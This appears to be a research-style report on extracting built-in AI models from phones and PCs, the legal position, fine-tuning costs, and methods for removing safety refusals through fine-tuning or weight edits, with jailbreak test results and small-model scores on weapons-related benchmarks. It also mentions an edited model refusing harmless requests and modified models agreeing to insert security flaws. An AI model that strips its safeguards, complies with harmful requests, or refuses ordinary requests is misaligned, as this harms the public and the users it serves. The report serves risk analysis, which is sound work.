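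Android can't prevent all extraction, though. Guyomard and colleagues extracted an image classifier from a Pixel phone and used the copy to make pictures that the original would misclassify. The classifier came from a different service than Gemini Nano, so this does not show that the Gemini Nano weights on phones are equally exposed.

**Phi Silica.** According to Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica*, the model is optimised for Copilot+ PCs in ways that other versions of Phi are not, so a copy running elsewhere might lose some of its speed advantage. Developers who only want to try the model have an easier option than extracting it. *Windows AI API troubleshooting* recommends experimental releases of Microsoft's software, which don't require the usual authorisation token.

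There is also no known fine-tuned version of an extracted Gemini Nano, no known version with its refusals removed, and no known commercial product that contains a copy. Preliminary web searches found none, but nobody has searched Hugging Face's listings systematically, and a company that used a copy would be unlikely to advertise it. Hugging Face labels QuietImpostor's second conversion "finetuned", but QuietImpostor describes it as the same model in a different format, with no further training.

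The failed conversions could explain the lack of derived models. Most people who fine-tune a model or remove its refusals use general-purpose software, and no one reported getting Gemini Nano to work in it. These people could also get a working Gemma model much more easily.

### Putting a copy into a product

A company that wanted to build an extracted model into an app would face problems that hobbyists can mostly ignore. It would have to distribute the weights to its customers, so the model's original vendor could get a copy of the app and compare the weights with its own. The company couldn't easily hide the weights from users, just as the vendor couldn't. Rounding the weights again or fine-tuning them slightly would change the numbers, but usually not enough to disguise where they came from.

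Whether the vendor could then stop the company depends on contracts, copyright and trade-secret law, and none of these gives a simple answer.

**Contracts.** Google's general terms of service forbid reverse engineering its machine-learning models to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, except where the law allows it. Google could argue that this covers taking the weights out of Chrome, but the uploader could answer that copying a readable file from one's own disk isn't reverse engineering. The 2024 upload links to Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which limits how people may use Google's models and gives no permission to redistribute them.

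A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Gemini Nano from Hugging Face may never have accepted Google's terms for Chrome, in which case Google would need another legal basis to act against them. Apple's position is stronger with its toolkit, because every developer who downloaded it had an account and accepted the terms. Apple could close that account, which might hurt a company that sells iPhone apps more than a lawsuit would.

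**Copyright.** Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. American law requires a human author, and although people choose a model's training text, architecture and training method, an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A vendor might compare weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though a machine produces it. But weights, unlike a compiled program, aren't a translation of anything the developers wrote.

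The EU's separate right for databases may not protect model weights. It rewards investment in collecting existing data, and the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2004 that investment in creating new data doesn't count. Weights are new data, created in training. The law also defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means little on its own.

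If copyright does protect the weights, a company that includes them in a product without a licence is infringing, even if it got its copy from someone else. The person who repackaged the first conversion wrote that its licence was "unknown", which for a business is much the same as having no licence. American law also forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. That rule would have little bearing on the 2024 copies, since Google's own library could open the Chrome file without anyone decrypting it, but it could matter to someone who extracted an encrypted model.

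**Trade secrets.** Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, so it avoids the main difficulty with copyright. But the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Google put a readable file on people's computers, and Chromium's security guidelines accept that users can see the weights. US federal law also treats reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product as a legitimate way to discover a secret. A vendor that encrypts its weights or makes developers accept restrictive terms has a better case, though that case weakens the longer a copy stays on a public website. Google's training data, methods and unrounded weights are still secret whatever happens to the file from Chrome.

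**Takedowns.** Under American copyright law, a vendor can ask the website hosting a copy to remove it without first going to court. The website usually complies, because doing so protects it from liability. If the uploader objects, the vendor has to sue to keep the file down. Meta used this procedure in 2023, after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked. GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a program for downloading the weights without a court deciding whether Meta held a copyright in them.

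There is no public record of Google trying this with Gemini Nano. In the discussion about compressing the model, one user doubted that the upload was genuine, claiming to have heard from Hugging Face staff that they would delete a real copy within 30 minutes. This is hearsay, and the fact that a copy was still there in 2026 suggests otherwise. Google may not have known about the uploads, thought them harmless or preferred not to draw attention to them. Its silence so far doesn't give anyone permission, and it could react differently to a commercial product. Google and Apple also run the main app stores for phones, so each could remove an app from its own store without going to court.

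Google's comments to Kerns and Gizmodo in May 2026, after the complaints about Chrome's unrequested download, were not about people copying the weights.

**Updates.** Even a company with no legal worries would have to maintain the model without the vendor's updates. A product built on the 2024 copy would keep that model's mistakes, including any Google has since corrected. The company could extract each new version, but it would have to repeat its testing every time and might have to redo the conversion.

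Each customer would also have to download more than a gigabyte of weights, a drawback that Browsertech Digest noted for any app that ships its own model. The customer's machine might already have a newer version of the same model.

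## Fine-tuning an extracted model: cost and limits

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples to teach it a task, style or habit its vendor didn't give it. This is cheap for a model the size of Gemini Nano, because it can be done on a good gaming laptop or in about an hour on a rented data-centre processor. Getting software that can both run the model correctly and train it is harder, and the people who converted Gemini Nano in 2024 never managed it.

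### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In training, software gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired answer, and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change to that weight would affect the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process with more examples. Full fine-tuning does this for every weight in the model. The most common method, Adam, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Training therefore stores four numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while running the model requires only the weight.

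LoRA avoids most of this by training only the two thin matrices B and A. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, also scaled their product, so that the model computes with

W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter counts. B starts out filled with zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect.

Suppose W measures 2,048 by 2,048, so it holds about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 16, B measures 2,048 by 16 and A measures 16 by 2,048. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as W. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can alter every number in W, but not independently, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A.

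Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only restricted changes of this kind, and their results mostly supported this. RoBERTa large, an older language model with 355 million weights, averaged 89.0 on a set of language tests with an adapter of 0.8 million numbers, and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues put adapters only in the parts of the network that relate words to one another. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that this placement fell short of full fine-tuning on larger models, and that they needed adapters throughout the network to match it.

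After training, anyone can add (α/r)BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model. It runs as fast as the original, and people who download it don't need to know it was made with an adapter.

### Memory and money

Training the 2024 copy of Gemini Nano takes more memory than storing its 3.24 billion weights, and the extra depends mainly on how many weights training changes. The table assumes an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model, about the share that Microsoft (2025) trained for one Phi Silica adapter. It also assumes 32 bits for each number that training changes or tracks.

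| Method | Original weights | Adapter, gradients and averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning at 32 bits | 13 GB | 39 GB | 52 GB |
| Adapter on a 16-bit model | 6.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 7 GB |
| Adapter on a 4-bit model | 1.6 GB | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB |

Storing some of these numbers at 16 bits reduces the memory needed for full fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues report that a model with 65 billion weights needs more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per weight. At that rate, Gemini Nano would need about 39 gigabytes, which would fit on a single large data-centre processor but not on a laptop's graphics card.

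These totals leave out the intermediate results that the software keeps while processing each example. For a model with 7 billion weights, Dettmers and colleagues measured 567 megabytes of these results, which they cut to 18 megabytes per example by recalculating most of them when needed. The 4-bit model itself took about 5 gigabytes, somewhat more than the weights alone would take at 4 bits each. At the same ratio of memory to weights, Gemini Nano would need between 2 and 3 gigabytes. Even with generous room for longer texts, training an adapter should fit on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming laptops have.

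Renting is also cheap. According to Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, training an adapter on the company's cloud service typically takes 45 to 60 minutes with an A100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2020. Cloud companies usually rent out A100s for a few dollars an hour, so ten attempts would probably cost less than $50.

Preparing the examples can take more effort than the training. Apple estimates that a basic task needs 100 to 1,000 examples and a complex one at least 5,000. The quality of the examples matters more than their number. Dettmers and colleagues got a better chatbot from 9,000 good examples than from 450,000 weaker ones. Another model can write the examples, as GPT-4o did for Microsoft's adapter.

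### Training on rounded weights

An extracted copy holds only rounded weights, and converting them to a wider format doesn't undo the rounding. Quantisation usually divides the weights into blocks and gives each block its own scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7 and the format allows only multiples of 0.1. Weights of 0.52 and 0.47 both become 0.5, and the file doesn't record their original values.

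Rounding also interferes with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes each weight by tiny amounts. If training changed 0.5 to 0.5001, the format would round it back to 0.5. Expanding all the weights to 16 or 32 bits before training solves this, but uses far more memory.

Dettmers and colleagues reduced the cost by keeping the original weights fixed at 4 bits and training an adapter at 16 bits. When the software reaches a matrix, it expands the weights to 16 bits for the calculation and adds the adapter's contribution. Gradients pass back through the expanded weights to the adapter, which is precise enough to record small changes. This method doesn't require the vendor's unrounded weights, because the adapter learns to correct the rounded model.

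In their experiments, training adapters on a quantised model worked as well as 16-bit fine-tuning. The models they compared included some with up to 3 billion weights, about the size of today's built-in ones. They had quantised these models themselves, in a format of their own design, so the result might not hold for every vendor's format. It seems to hold for at least one built-in model, Phi Silica, since Microsoft trained its adapters on the quantised version.

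Apple's 2-bit weights could be harder to fine-tune. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *CLoQ* that rounding makes adapters harder to train, and that their remedy helps most at 2 bits. They choose starting values for the adapter that cancel part of the rounding error. This requires comparing the rounded model with the original, which someone with an extracted copy doesn't have. Some other methods described in *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) need only the rounded weights.

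Still, Apple uses an adapter to recover lost quality, which shows that 2-bit weights don't rule the method out. Apple also rounded the weights during training, which may have left less damage to repair than rounding them afterwards would have. No outsider seems to have published an attempt to train on the 2-bit weights from a device.

Rounding also makes it harder to combine the adapter with the model after training. If the adapter changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.513, the 4-bit format can't store the new value. The owner of the copy can keep the adapter as a separate file, save the combined model at 16 bits in a file four times the size, or round the weights again and risk losing some of what the adapter learned.

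None of these methods helps if the software implements the model's architecture incorrectly, because training will then use the adapter's small capacity to try to correct nonsense output. Even official files can produce nonsense. In *Insufficient memory for Foundational Model Adapter Training*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer switched Apple's model to a 16-bit format to save memory, and it output the syllable "Vac" repeatedly. Nobody in the thread explained why.

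### Apple's adapter toolkit

Apple's toolkit included the base model's files and working code for training it, so developers didn't have to reconstruct anything. Of the three vendors, Apple came closest to distributing its built-in model in a form that people could train.

The file was much larger than the model on an iPhone. One developer in the forum thread gave the file's size as 12.7 gigabytes, enough for about 3.2 billion 32-bit numbers. The size alone doesn't show whether these numbers are more precise than the 2-bit weights on the device, since converting those weights to 32 bits would produce a file just as large.

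On a Mac, the toolkit needs at least 32 gigabytes of memory. A laptop with 18 gigabytes and a desktop Mac with 16 both ran out of memory while generating text, before any training. One developer, who had already moved the work to a rented A100, reported that the second version of the toolkit used 26 gigabytes to generate text and reached 40 gigabytes after a single pass through the training examples.

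These are individual complaints, but they show that a real toolkit can use far more memory than the 2.1 gigabytes in the table. Part of the difference comes from loading the weights at 32 bits instead of 4. One developer also suspected that Apple's sample code was failing to release unused memory.

Each finished adapter took up about 160 megabytes. If each parameter was stored in 16 bits, that would be about 80 million parameters, or 2.5% as many as the model has. Apple advised developers to keep adapters on a server so that each customer downloaded only the one for their version of the model.

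An adapter's matrices B and A are corrections to a particular weight matrix W, so they no longer fit once W changes. Apple planned to release a new toolkit with every new version of the model. *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (Crosley, 2026) quotes a warning in Apple's documentation that an app will produce an error on a device without a compatible adapter.

Apple gave up this plan in June 2026, when it ended support for adapters from OS 27 onwards. The reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* gave no reason. The same month, Apple announced Core AI, a framework for running developers' own models on its devices. It includes tools for converting models from standard training software, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Developers can therefore fine-tune an open-weight model and put it in an app, although customers will have to download the whole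 model instead of a 160-megabyte adapter. Apple also promised to make the Foundation Models framework open source that summer, but that doesn't mean it will publish the model's weights.

Developers who downloaded the toolkit before then may still have the older model's files. Apple's terms still bind them, but Apple has no technical way to retrieve the files, so people worried about permanent loss of control could count the toolkit as a release too. In Crosley's account of the programming interface, an app loads an adapter together with a setting for Apple's guardrails, the filters around the model. Those filters are built into Apple's operating systems, so they would be absent on a developer's Linux machine.

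### Microsoft's adapters for Phi Silica

Microsoft lets developers fine-tune Phi Silica without handling its base weights. They upload training examples, Microsoft's cloud service trains an adapter, and they download only the adapter. Their app then loads it into the copy of Phi Silica already on the customer's PC. The service gives someone seeking the base weights nothing they couldn't get from the PC.

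SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the programme began as a public preview in May 2025, at first only for PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips. Microsoft declared the interface for loading adapters stable on 21 May 2026 in its *Windows App SDK 2.0 release notes* (2026), though its description of the model still lists the interface as experimental. The same update added a specific error for incompatible adapters, so Phi Silica's adapters also depend on the version of the model.

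Microsoft's safeguards also apply when Phi Silica runs with an adapter. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but it can't disable the separate filter in the Windows interface.

The best public evidence of what an adapter can do for a built-in model comes from Microsoft, which trained one to help Phi Silica write multiple-choice questions for Kahoot!, a quiz platform. GPT-4o wrote about 13,000 sample questions from teaching materials. Microsoft used 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. With the adapter, automatic checks of features such as length rejected 75% fewer questions.

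Microsoft then asked people to compare 2,350 pairs of questions without knowing which version had written each one. They favoured the adapter's questions, by what Microsoft calls a "4.6X uplift". The difference was smaller with a panel of AI judges, which picked the adapter's question in 22.5% of cases and the original model's in 14.5%, which implies that most comparisons had no winner. All these figures come from Microsoft's own tests.

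The adapter followed a format better than the original model did, but it still made mistakes, and Microsoft had to repeat the format in the instructions it sent with each request. The test also provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a small model new facts, because Phi Silica received the relevant fact and some context with every request. Microsoft warns that narrow training data can make a model lose some of its general knowledge and ability. Its example is a model trained only on sports that does poorly on other topics. A poorly trained model may also repeat its training examples word for word.

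## Removing refusals from the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals in the same way that it can erase some of its general knowledge. Researchers have removed the refusals from many open-weight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, often with little damage to their other abilities. Doing this to one model with 8 billion parameters cost less than 50 cents in computing. No one is known to have done it to an extracted built-in model, so it is an inference that these results apply to such models.

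### How built-in models refuse as shipped

*UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes two kinds of refusal. In a system-level refusal, the system blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, while in a model-level refusal, the model writes that it can't help. An extracted copy keeps only model-level refusals.

The main public test of Apple's on-device model mixes the two. For *A First Look*, the security company CyCraft sent 2,280 jailbreak prompts to the model in a pre-release version of macOS from June 2025. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 (the attack worked) to 1 (the model refused or gave a harmless answer). Apple's model averaged 0.995, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model of about the same size, averaged 0.929.

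However, CyCraft gave full marks whenever Apple's guardrail blocked a request, and the guardrail blocked most of the attacks before the model wrote anything. The 99.5% therefore measures the model and guardrail together and is a poor guide to how often the weights alone would refuse. CyCraft describes no such guardrail for the other models, so Apple's lead may come more from the guardrail than from the model's training. In a separate test of 196 attempts to override a developer's instructions, Apple's model and guardrail together resisted 70.4%, barely more than the open-weight Qwen3-4B at 69.5%.

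CyCraft also had a second model repeatedly rewrite 50 harmful requests in response to the answers from Apple's model. Most still failed, but 13 produced technical detail that CyCraft thought an attacker could use. By then, those 13 requests read like proposals for academic research or security exercises. CyCraft judged the answers by reading them and doesn't report testing whether the methods would work. Still, the requests got past both the filter and the refusal training on an unmodified Mac, and CyCraft didn't have to extract the model or change its weights.

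Apple describes its testing in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple combined human reviewers with automatic grading, and used sensitive material in tasks such as summarising, brainstorming and answering questions. Testers also tried to provoke harmful output from the finished features, looking for risks specific to each region. Apple assessed the models separately from the features, and only the model assessments are relevant to an extracted copy. Phi Silica also runs behind a filter, so anyone testing its refusals through Windows would have the same difficulty as CyCraft.

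### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training changes how a model responds to certain requests but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. For example, it may teach a model to decline requests to make toxic gas from cleaning products, but the model still needs the facts about which products give off the gas when mixed to warn someone who is about to clean a bathroom.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, so the model answers a request that it still registers as harmful.

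Young (2026) reviews similar findings in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* Abliteration is a popular name for removing refusals by editing a model's weights directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to produce less toxic text, but the model only learned to bypass its ability to produce such text and did not lose it. In another, the weights that mattered most for safety made up about 3% of the total, and researchers could separate them from the weights that made the model useful. If refusal depends on so small a part of a model, someone can disable it without disturbing much else.

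### Removing refusals by further training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models were the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then sent each model 330 new harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

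| Harmful training examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Training the Llama model on ten examples took only five weight updates. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, which Qi and colleagues concluded makes "relatively surface-level changes". The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than just memorised a few answers.

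Even training on harmless data weakened refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the Llama model's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. Someone who fine-tunes an extracted model to write quiz questions might therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to, and would have no vendor's filter to block harmful replies.

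Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that training adapters is enough to remove most refusals. They trained adapters for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused 5. Because automatic counts can miss refusals, a person also read all of the modified model's answers. The model's score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, went from 0.62 before the modification to 0.63 after it. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their training examples or exact method, to make the work harder to copy, so readers cannot compare their sample size with the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used.

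These costs soon fell. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard fine-tuning removed it from Llama 3 8B in about five minutes on a single A100, a data-centre processor, for under $0.50. Gemini Nano has less than half as many parameters, so the computing should cost even less once someone has the model working in training software.

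Removing a model's refusals can produce an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with the same version of the model can add to their own copy without repeating the work.

### One direction inside the model

The second route requires no further training. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity at that point. Each layer of the network updates the list. A list of only two numbers could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper.

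Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers. The first measures how much the request concerns computer security, and the second measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. A question about securing one's own home network might give (3, 0), and a request for help breaking into a neighbour's might give (3, 4). Always setting the second number to zero turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), so the model keeps the information about the topic but treats the harmful request like the harmless one. Adding 4 to the second number instead makes the model refuse both requests.

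In real models, refusal corresponds to a particular combination of thousands of numbers, which is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together these tests show that the direction helps to cause refusals.

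Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. Unlike fine-tuning, this change requires no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that the computing would cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. They did not think their method made publishing weights much more dangerous, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

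The method's success depended partly on the standing instructions that a developer adds to every request. When Arditi and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with Meta's default instructions and 79.9% without them. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% with or without such instructions. The higher Llama figure is the relevant one for an extracted copy, because whoever has the copy can leave out the vendor's instructions.

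The edit did little damage to most other abilities. Gemma 7B's score on a test of school maths problems fell from 32.0 to 31.3, and its MMLU score rose from 51.7 to 51.8. Both changes are small enough to be chance. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gemma 7B's score fell from 47.1 to 44.7. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

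### What research since 2025 has changed

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, of questions with missing information, and of tasks that the model couldn't do.

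Each kind of refusal had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were almost unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them made it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction therefore doesn't explain refusal in general, but erasing one can be enough for someone who only wants to remove the safety refusals.

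#### Do newer models resist better?

Some developers of removal methods claim that newer models are harder to edit. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using several methods on each, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused. The pair closest in size to built-in models was Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Before editing, Qwen2.5-7B refused 72.1% of the requests and Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.5%. After editing, Qwen2.5-7B still refused between 4.7% and 52.6%, depending on the method, and Qwen3.5-4B between 18.0% and 73.8%.

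The newer model kept more of its refusals under every method, but it also had more to begin with. For the methods that erase directions, that initial difference accounts for nearly all of the gap after editing. Chance also affects the results, since repeating the same edit with a different random starting point typically changed them by about 9 percentage points.

The larger models showed no consistent pattern. One method left the newer OLMo model refusing 65.0% of requests, compared with 3.6% for its predecessor. Another left Gemma 4 31B, a larger relative of the model behind Gemini Nano 4, refusing 0.6%, compared with 26.6% for the older Gemma. A third left the same Gemma 4 model refusing slightly more often than before the edit. A person who wants to remove refusals needs only one method that works, so a model's resistance to the others offers little protection. Young also gave every method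 the same limited number of attempts, and someone who made more might do better.

Developers can train models to resist this kind of editing, with mixed results. Young cites work in which researchers trained models on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Editing then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models. In another study, training Llama-3-8B against the edit cut the edit's success rate from 53% to 10%. A vendor could train a built-in model this way before shipping it, and an extracted copy would keep the defence because it would be in the weights.

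But such defences tend to work only against the attack they were designed for. Some that protect against malicious fine-tuning did little against direct edits to the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who could try many variants and keep the best still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 99% against the undefended model. This fits AISI's warning that a few dozen examples can undo current tamper resistance.

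#### Losses of ability

Removing refusals sometimes has more side effects than Arditi and colleagues found. In the toy example, the vertical axis represented only refusal. Suppose instead that someone erases the direction (0.6, 0.8), which combines refusal with some of the topic. The harmless question at (3, 0) would then move to (1.92, −1.44). The model would lose some information about the topic, and its answers to harmless questions would change too.

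*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) measured such damage in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest effects were on school maths problems, where scores changed by between a gain of 1.5 percentage points and a loss of 18.8, more than a quarter of the original score, depending on the model and method. The gain is about the size of the test's margin of error, but the loss is far larger. Maths may be especially sensitive because it takes several steps, and an error in one carries through to the rest. Severe damage was avoidable, since two simpler methods changed maths scores by an average of less than 0.3 points across the three models with full results.

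*Gemma 4 E4B*, a community comparison by DreamFast, covers 23 modified copies of a small open model related to Gemini Nano 4. The copies' compliance with harmful requests ranged from 30.8%, the same as the original, to 100%. The most downloaded copy complied with only 72% and scored 20.9 points lower than the original in maths.

### Complying, making sense and being right

Studies of refusal removal can measure whether a model stops refusing, whether its answer is coherent, and whether the answer is correct and useful. People often confuse these outcomes. For example, a modified model asked for a malicious program might agree but then repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, in which case it has only stopped refusing. It might also write something that looks like a program but doesn't run, which is coherent but not useful, or it might write a program that works, which achieves all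 three outcomes.

The simplest measure searches replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and it would count all three as successes. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, so they also had a second model judge whether each reply contained harmful content. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 for a similar purpose. Such judges filter out many empty or incoherent replies, but they assess whether an answer looks harmful without anyone having to run the program or check the chemistry.

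Even the count of refusals is uncertain. Young's 2026 study found that keyword searches and an automatic judge differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model. It also cites research that measured how well such methods agree with human judgements, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Keyword searches scored 0.37, the judge that Young used scored 0.61, and the best judges scored about 0.81. A difference of a few points between two edited models is therefore weak evidence that one refuses more than the other.

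Removing refusals lets a model use the abilities it already has but doesn't add new ones. In one experiment that Young cites, erasing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, modified coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

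Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. To measure this safely, researchers trained models to refuse harmless subjects, where anyone can check the answers, and then used jailbreaks to get around the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. That figure is a worst case, since some jailbreaks garble a request far more than others, and it may not apply to edited weights, since the jailbreaks mostly changed the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that maths scores barely changed after editing the weights, which suggests that a careful edit reduces ability much less.

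Some misuse doesn't require correct answers, though. The sample outputs that Lermen and colleagues published include a fake newspaper article claiming that smoking has no real health risks. Such an article only has to be fluent and convincing, so the second outcome is enough for this kind of text.

### Applying these results to extracted models

All of these removals were done on open-weight models, or on GPT-3.5 Turbo through its developer's own service. Extracted built-in models would probably give similar results, because they are the same kind of network and their vendors teach them to refuse in broadly similar ways. Their small size is not an obstacle, since the models that Arditi and colleagues edited included ones with 1.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The inference is safest for Gemini Nano 4, because people have already removed the refusals from its close relative, Gemma 4 E4B.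 It is weaker for Apple's models and Phi Silica, which have no such relative.

The inference could still fail for several reasons, the first of which is a lack of suitable software. Erasing a direction requires a program that can read the model's internal activity and change its weights. The hobbyists who converted Gemini Nano in 2024 never got it working in software that could do this or fine-tune it. Without such software, neither method can remove the refusals, however weak they are.

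**Rounding the weights** of an edited model back to a coarse format might also undo part of the edit, as it can with fine-tuning, unless the owner saves the result at 16 bits. Lermen and colleagues succeeded with 8-bit weights, and one of the methods in Young's 2025 comparison processed models at 4 bits with almost no loss in maths ability. Neither study tested weights as coarse as Apple's, which are stored at 2 bits.

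Young notes that some changes to a network's design can weaken an edit that works on other networks. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has an unusual design that loads different groups of weights for different prompts. If its refusals depend partly on which groups it loads, an edit that works on one kind of request might fail on another. Fine-tuning might also fail on some kinds of request unless the training examples covered enough of them.

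Finally, the vendor's safety training may be stronger or weaker than that of the open-weight models. A vendor that expected extraction could have trained its model to resist editing, but one that relies on a separate filter has less need to train strong refusals into the weights. CyCraft's results are compatible with the second case for Apple, since the guardrail stopped most attacks before the model could refuse. If the model's own refusals are weak, an extracted copy might comply with many harmful requests without any modification.

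## How much harm a small model can help with once it stops refusing

Once a model stops refusing, the harm it can help with depends on its abilities. Models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters write fluent, persuasive text, which is most of what a phishing or propaganda campaign needs from them. They also answer many exam questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, but are bad at working out why a laboratory procedure would fail. They can complete almost none of the harder hacking exercises on their own. The strongest counterexample is a 7-billion-parameter model that a security company trained to write malware.

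Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Built-in models mostly have 2 to 4 billion, so they would probably do somewhat worse, although newer small models tend to beat older ones of the same size. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, so this comparison doesn't apply to it.

### Biology and chemistry

Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work. Its developers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for 18 models, three of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, on WMDP and two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. In ProtocolQA, the model chooses among remedies for a problem with a biological procedure, and in BioLP-Bench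 it has to find a mistake hidden in a procedure.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Best model" is the highest score that any of the 18 reached.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-8B | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 71.6 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 53.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 | 79.4 | 43.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 46.3 | 19.4 | 52.8 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
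| BioLP-Bench | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 38.4 |

All three small models beat the experts on WMDP, but the expert scores come from only two people per subject, who had to answer from memory. The models also benefit from the four-option format, in which guessing alone gives 25%. Llama-3.1-8B's 53.2% in chemistry is what a model would score if it knew about 38% of the answers and guessed the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same chemistry questions, cautions that they don't test whether a model can help someone interactively or apply its knowledge to a task with several steps.

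Troubleshooting is closer to what a would-be attacker needs, and the small models are far behind at it. On BioLP-Bench, which isn't multiple choice, the best of them found fewer than one in eight of the mistakes. Qwen-2.5-7B did about as well as random guessing on ProtocolQA.

Much larger models also do poorly on open-ended laboratory questions. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the models had to supply the answers. Every model in the comparison scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. But all the models beat the human average of 40% on a different set of virology questions, so how models compare with people depends a good deal on the test.

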